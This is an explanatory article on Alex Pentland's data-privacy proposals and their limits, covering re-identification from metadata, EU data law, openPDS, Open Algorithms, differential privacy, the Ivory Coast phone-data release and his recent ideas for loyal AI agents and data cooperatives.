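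Thees and colleagues had no human investigator to compare the system with, and a sample of 43 is too small to give a rate for the population. But they attached names to traces, which nobody had done in the card study. They also searched by hand and judged that public information was enough to name 25 of the volunteers. For the other 18, even knowing where they lived and worked did not lead to a single name. People listed in a public residential register were easier to name than those with little presence online.

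## What did Pentland want in place of anonymization?

Pentland wanted people to control the records about them, and he wanted outsiders to query those records where they were stored. He had argued for individual control since 2009, well before the phone study. The finding that a few points can expose a whole trace strengthened the case for keeping the records in place.

### Personally identifiable information

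Many privacy laws apply only to personally identifiable information (PII), data that name a person or can single one out. The card study argued that the usual definitions of PII fail for metadata. Some American laws protect only listed items, such as names, home addresses and phone numbers. The card data contained nothing on such a list, yet four purchases were enough to single out most of the cardholders.

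Other definitions are open-ended. The EU's draft data protection regulation covered information about any "identifiable person", and the German phone company Deutsche Telekom used the standard that re-identification is "not possible". De Montjoye, Pentland and their co-authors thought a company could probably never prove that re-identification was impossible, and that such a standard could stop most data sharing. They called instead for "a more quantitative assessment of the likelihood of reidentification", and for interactive systems in place of published files.

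### Are probabilities a useful basis for policy?

Ten weeks later, de Montjoye and Pentland seemed to reject the assessment they had asked for. In their reply to critics, on the letters page that opened with *A new privacy debate*, they wrote that estimated probabilities of re-identification "are not a useful basis for policy". The phrase "useful basis for policy" comes from a 2014 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. They applied it first to de-identification and then to estimates of risk.

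The two statements conflict if taken literally, but they can both be true if they refer to different numbers. Unicity assumes that an intruder already knows some of a person's points. The critics wanted the probability that an intruder would actually learn those points and match them to the right person, which requires guesses about the intruder. Someone can consistently want the first number and distrust the second. *openPDS*, a 2014 paper by de Montjoye, Shmueli, Pentland and colleagues that describes a data system, had already suggested a use for unicity. A system could use a formula like the one from the phone study to determine how coarse its answers need to be.

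But somebody still has to decide how many points to assume an intruder knows. For the coarsest card data, assuming four purchases or ten would determine whether the data looked safe. Unicity can give a good reason to withhold a dataset, but it can't show that releasing one is safe without some estimate of what intruders know. De Montjoye and colleagues, again including Pentland, also returned to likelihood in their 2018 comment on phone data, where they called one risk "moderate" without giving a number.

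The 2015 reply ended by reaffirming de Montjoye's remark to Bohannon, about sensitive personal information, that "the open sharing of raw data sets is not the future". De Montjoye had added that researchers should bring the computation to the data. The reply inserted "deidentified metadata" in brackets after "raw", which made clear that removing names was not enough. In a letter on the same page, Meyer and Gotz instead proposed letting medical researchers continue to use identifiable data and regulating how people store, pass on and exploit it.

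### European law since 2025

The card study overstated how strict EU law is. The test under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is whether anyone could identify a person by means "reasonably likely to be used", so nobody has to prove that re-identification is impossible.

In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice applied the test to pseudonymized data, in which codes replace names. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymized form. The court held that such data can be personal for the body that holds the key to the codes and not personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The Board still had to disclose to the commenters who would receive their comments.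 In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus, to write a similar test into the GDPR's definition of personal data. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to the change.

Under this test, a bank's coded card records would probably be personal data for a retailer with a loyalty scheme, but perhaps not for a researcher with nothing to match them to. As language models make searching cheaper, more recipients will have reasonable means of finding a name, so the records will count as personal data for more of them.

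### The New Deal on Data

Pentland's own legal proposal was about control. As Pentland explained in *Reality Mining of Mobile Communications* (2009), a chapter in a World Economic Forum report, he borrowed three rights of ownership from English common law:

- **Possession:** a company holds your data as a Swiss bank holds money, and you can take them out whenever you like.
- **Use:** nobody uses the data unless you opt in, and you can withdraw them if you dislike what a company does with them.
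- **Disposal:** you can destroy the data or move them elsewhere.

Pentland added a fourth principle, that policy should encourage people to combine huge amounts of anonymous data for the common good. At that time he still relied on anonymity to make this safe. In *Society's Nervous System* (2011), he narrowed the ownership claim so that individuals would own a copy of the data about them and companies would keep the internal records they needed to operate.

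Pentland wanted to increase data sharing by giving people the right to refuse it. In his 2012 talk, he said that companies had locked the data in "silos", where nobody could use them for good or ill. The most valuable data belonged to banks, phone companies and medical companies, which regulators watched closely. He argued that if customers controlled the data, these companies could ask them for permission and offer something in return, and people who felt well treated would willingly share.

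Pentland gave no figures for how many people would agree to share their data, and some of his plans need almost everyone to take part. A health authority can't follow influenza from person to person if half the people have opted out. In the same talk, he said that he could see some of a person's behaviour and infer the rest by comparing them with the people around them. If so, individual control is limited, because someone who withholds their data is still partly exposed by friends who share theirs.

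Pentland has described the proposal as very influential. He wrote in 2011 that he had persuaded the Forum to begin talks with regulators and the heads of large companies. In 2012 he said the idea had turned into a proposed American "Consumer Data Bill of Rights" and an EU declaration on data rights. A year later, in *Why I'm calling for a New Deal on Data*, Pentland (2013) saw it developing in British, European and American rules. He also noted there that he had become an adviser to a data business of the phone company Telefónica. *Digital Economy Lab Fellow Alex "Sandy" Pentland*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, where he now works, says discussions he began co-leading at Davos in 2008 are widely recognised as the "genesis" of the GDPR. These accounts come from Pentland and his employer. The EU had had a data protection directive since 1995, so the talks can at most have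 shaped a law that already had a long history.

### openPDS and SafeAnswers

Rights of this kind need somewhere to put the data. openPDS is a personal data store, a secure space on a server that the individual controls or rents. SafeAnswers is the part that deals with outsiders. De Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues illustrate it with a music app that wants to choose the next song:

1. The app's developer writes a small program that can choose a song from the listener's data.
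2. The listener sees which data the program will read and examples of the answers it will send, and decides whether to install it in the store.
3. When the app needs a song, it sends a request to the store.
4. The program runs inside a sandbox, a closed environment where it can read only the data the listener approved.
5. The store checks the result and sends out the name of one song.

The app never receives the listener's locations or activity. The system reduces high-dimensional data to an answer with very few dimensions, which is less likely to identify anyone. The same method works for groups. If a shop wants to know how many of its customers are nearby, each customer's data store checks whether that customer is nearby, and the data stores exchange encrypted messages to compute the total. The shop receives the total but no information about individual customers.

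The team tried the system in a month-long study of people with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder and a comparison group, and had begun another with 70 young parents in Trento, Italy. These trials could show that the software ran and that participants felt comfortable with it, but they did not test it against an attacker.

The protection depends largely on what counts as a safe answer. An app might need only the city its user is in, but if it requests that every hour, it builds up a location trace, though a coarser one than the original. The system's designers knew this and listed automatic checking of the installed programs as future work.

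### Open Algorithms

Phone companies and banks hold most metadata in their own databases, and few people have a personal store. The Open Algorithms project (OPAL) applies the same idea to those databases. According to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *OPAL Case Study*, its founders included the MIT Media Lab, Imperial College London and the phone company Orange, and they worked closely with the governments of Senegal and Colombia.

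*Open Algorithms for Identity Federation* (Hardjono and Pentland, 2017) describes how a query works. Experts first vet a set of algorithms for bias and privacy risks. An outsider picks one and sends a digitally signed request to the company that holds the data. The company checks the signature and the sender's identity, runs the algorithm on its own machines so that the raw data never leave, and returns a signed answer. If several companies join a network, a gateway passes the request to the right members, and any member may refuse it, for instance if it notices a series of related questions.

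Two of the project's rules are harder to follow than they look. The first is that companies must get people's explicit consent before including their data in a given algorithm's run, which is a heavy demand on an operator with millions of customers. The second is that answers must not release PII without consent. This rule uses PII to define a safe answer, though Pentland had co-written the argument that PII is an inadequate test for metadata. Hardjono and Pentland add that the rule may mean giving out only aggregates, but aggregates can expose people too.

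### What two answers can reveal

Suppose a bank answers questions only about groups of at least 100 cardholders. An outsider knows four purchases by a colleague, Anna, and no other cardholder made all four. The outsider asks:

1. How many cardholders paid at the fertility clinic in March? The answer is 212.
2. How many paid there in March, leaving out anyone who made these four purchases? The answer is 211.

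Anna was a customer of the clinic. Each answer described a large group, so the minimum group size did not protect her. High unicity makes published traces dangerous, and it also makes this attack possible, because an outsider can write a question that leaves out exactly one person.

OPAL's fixed menu of algorithms would help, since the bank need not offer a question with such an exclusion. But ordinary settings, such as dates and districts, can sometimes have the same effect. If Anna was the only customer from a certain district on 9 March, someone can take that district's total for the month and subtract its totals up to 8 March and from 10 March, which leaves Anna's total for that day.

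A system can also refuse questions that overlap too much. De Montjoye and colleagues noted in 2014 that a refusal may itself reveal information. If the bank refuses the second question only when the two groups differ by one person, its refusal confirms that Anna was there. Two outsiders could also ask one question each and combine the answers. Checking every combination is also impractical, because calculating exactly how much privacy remains after three or more releases is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case.

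Another reply is to add random noise. Differential privacy, the best-known version, limits how much any answer can depend on one person. Let b be the privacy budget for a question. For every possible answer,

P(answer, with Anna's data) ≤ e<sup>b</sup> × P(answer, without Anna's data)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. For a count, the system can meet this guarantee by adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/b. With b = 0.1, each count is typically off by about 14, which hides a difference of one. The budgets of the two questions add up to 0.2, and e<sup>0.2</sup> is about 1.22. An outsider who thought there was a 50% chance that Anna had been to the clinic could become at most 55% sure.

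An error of 14 matters little in a count of 20,000 but makes a count of 20 useless. This is why Cynthia Dwork, one of the method's inventors, told Bohannon that it works best with a lot of data. The guarantee also weakens with every question. If the system draws fresh noise each time, someone who asks each question 10,000 times and averages the answers can reduce the error to about 0.14 and see the difference. The bank therefore has to track how much of the budget has been used and stop answering when none is left.

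SafeAnswers can't rely on differential privacy for everything, because differential privacy suits totals over many people and a music app needs an answer about one listener. Here its designers proposed watching for suspicious behaviour, such as an app that used to request a location three times a day and now requests it every minute. Logs of every question also allow an audit, which may deter misuse and help to punish it, but only after the app has received the answer.

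### Four ways to give access

The 2018 comment on phone data is the most practical statement that carries Pentland's name. Some of the researchers who wrote it had been unable to get phone data in time during the Ebola crisis, and the comment says that refusing access also does harm. It proposes four models for cases where outsiders need only aggregate results.

| Model | What outsiders get | Recommended for | Main privacy risk |
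|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | An altered copy of the records, under contract | Early exploration by moderately trusted groups | Re-identification from known locations |
| Indicators or synthetic data | Statistics, or artificial records that imitate them | Open publication of established measures | Harm to an ethnic, religious or other group |
| Remote access | Supervised use on the company's systems | Urgent or confirmatory work by highly trusted researchers | Re-identification of a targeted person |
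| Question and answer | Answers only | Routine use by many outsiders | A break-in at the server |

For a question-and-answer system, de Montjoye and colleagues recommended checks on the code, strict control of how it combines people's data, and carefully added noise. The "moderate" risk mentioned above is that someone gets past these protections and learns about a particular person. Limited release is still on the list, so Pentland had not entirely given up on sharing individual records.

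### The Ivory Coast phone records

The best test of his practice is a release of that kind from Data for Development, a contest Orange announced in 2012 that gave researchers phone data from Ivory Coast. The original records covered 2.5 billion calls and texts among about 5 million people over 150 days, but Orange released only parts of them. *Challenges and Potential Opportunities of Mobile Phone Call Detail Records*, a review of health research, lists hourly traffic between antennas, two weeks of movements for a random sample of 50,000 people, and longer traces that gave locations only by district. Another file showed who called whom within small networks.

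Pentland was enthusiastic about the release. In a 2013 talk, reported in Leach's *From Beavers to Smart Cars to Ivory Coast with Sandy Pentland*, he called it possibly the first attempt at a global "data commons". One team had found that a few extra bus routes could improve public transport by 10%. Aggregation, anonymization and a contract protected the data, and Pentland thought this was a practical, though imperfect, way forward. Leach also quotes Elizabeth Bruce, who ran a big data programme at MIT, as writing that several of the research groups had looked for a way to re-identify people, but none had found one.

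Orange had asked two computer scientists, Kumar Sharad and George Danezis, to test the data before release, and their result was less comforting. In the file of calling networks, each person had a different code in every network, so that nobody could join the networks. Sharad and Danezis showed in *De-anonymizing D4D Datasets* how to join them anyway. They described each person by how many contacts each of that person's contacts had. Someone whose four contacts have 5, 9, 14 and 30 contacts of their own will probably show the same pattern in another network. On a public set of email records arranged in the same way, the method matched over 98% of the people who were directly connected to the centre of both networks.

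Orange then cut the number of networks in the file from about 8,300 to 5,000 and removed many of the links, along with the number, length and direction of calls. Sharad and Danezis (2014), in *An Automated Social Graph De-anonymization Technique*, trained a program to recognise people under the new rules and concluded that the changes still did not guarantee anonymity. Pintér (2024), in *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, cites the first analysis as showing that the contest's anonymization was inadequate, but doesn't mention that it examined a preliminary version.

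The two accounts are compatible if "re-identification" means attaching a name, because Sharad and Danezis linked records of the same person without naming anyone. But "no path" was too strong a claim, because linking is a step towards naming. An outsider could compare the joined network with a social network that has names. The two-week movement records were also the kind of data in which the phone study had found high unicity.

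Circumstances probably protected the Ivorian customers as much as the anonymization did. Only selected teams had the data, and they were under contract. Sharad and Danezis also noted that few Ivorians had much of an online presence, so a foreign researcher had little to match the data against. A neighbour was a greater danger, because in the preliminary data some villages had one antenna and only a few heavy callers.

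In *What big data can do for the poor*, Pentland (2013) called for a data commons that was "freely available" and still protected privacy. By 2018 he had signed a paper that classed the Orange contest as a limited release and said that altering the records was increasingly not enough to justify publishing them openly. Under its scheme, only indicators and synthetic data belong in a free commons.

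### Loyal agents and data cooperatives

Pentland's recent proposals reshape the personal data store. *The Power of Choice*, Legaltech Monitor's November 2025 report of one of his talks, describes a "loyal agent", a private AI system that a person owns and that uses their data without sharing it. According to the notes to an undated episode of the Secure Talk Podcast, such agents would have a legal duty to serve their users' interests, as doctors and lawyers do. The notes also report his view that audit trails and liability matter more than "premature regulation".

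The arrangement resembles SafeAnswers, with a general-purpose agent in place of a small program for each app. It has the same weakness, because an agent that compares insurance prices or books a doctor has to disclose some information, and a company that regularly deals with it can combine what it learns. A general-purpose agent may also be harder to check, because nobody can list its possible answers in advance as openPDS did for the music app.

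He has also moved beyond the individual bargain of the New Deal. *Why AI Keeps Failing Society*, a December 2025 SuperDataScience interview, presents his idea of data unions, a kind of successor to labour unions. Members would pool their data in a cooperative and use it to get better prices and avoid scams. The cooperative could negotiate terms with a bank that no single customer could get. It would also hold a large pool of linked personal records, so it would need the same protections as the bank when outsiders query its data.
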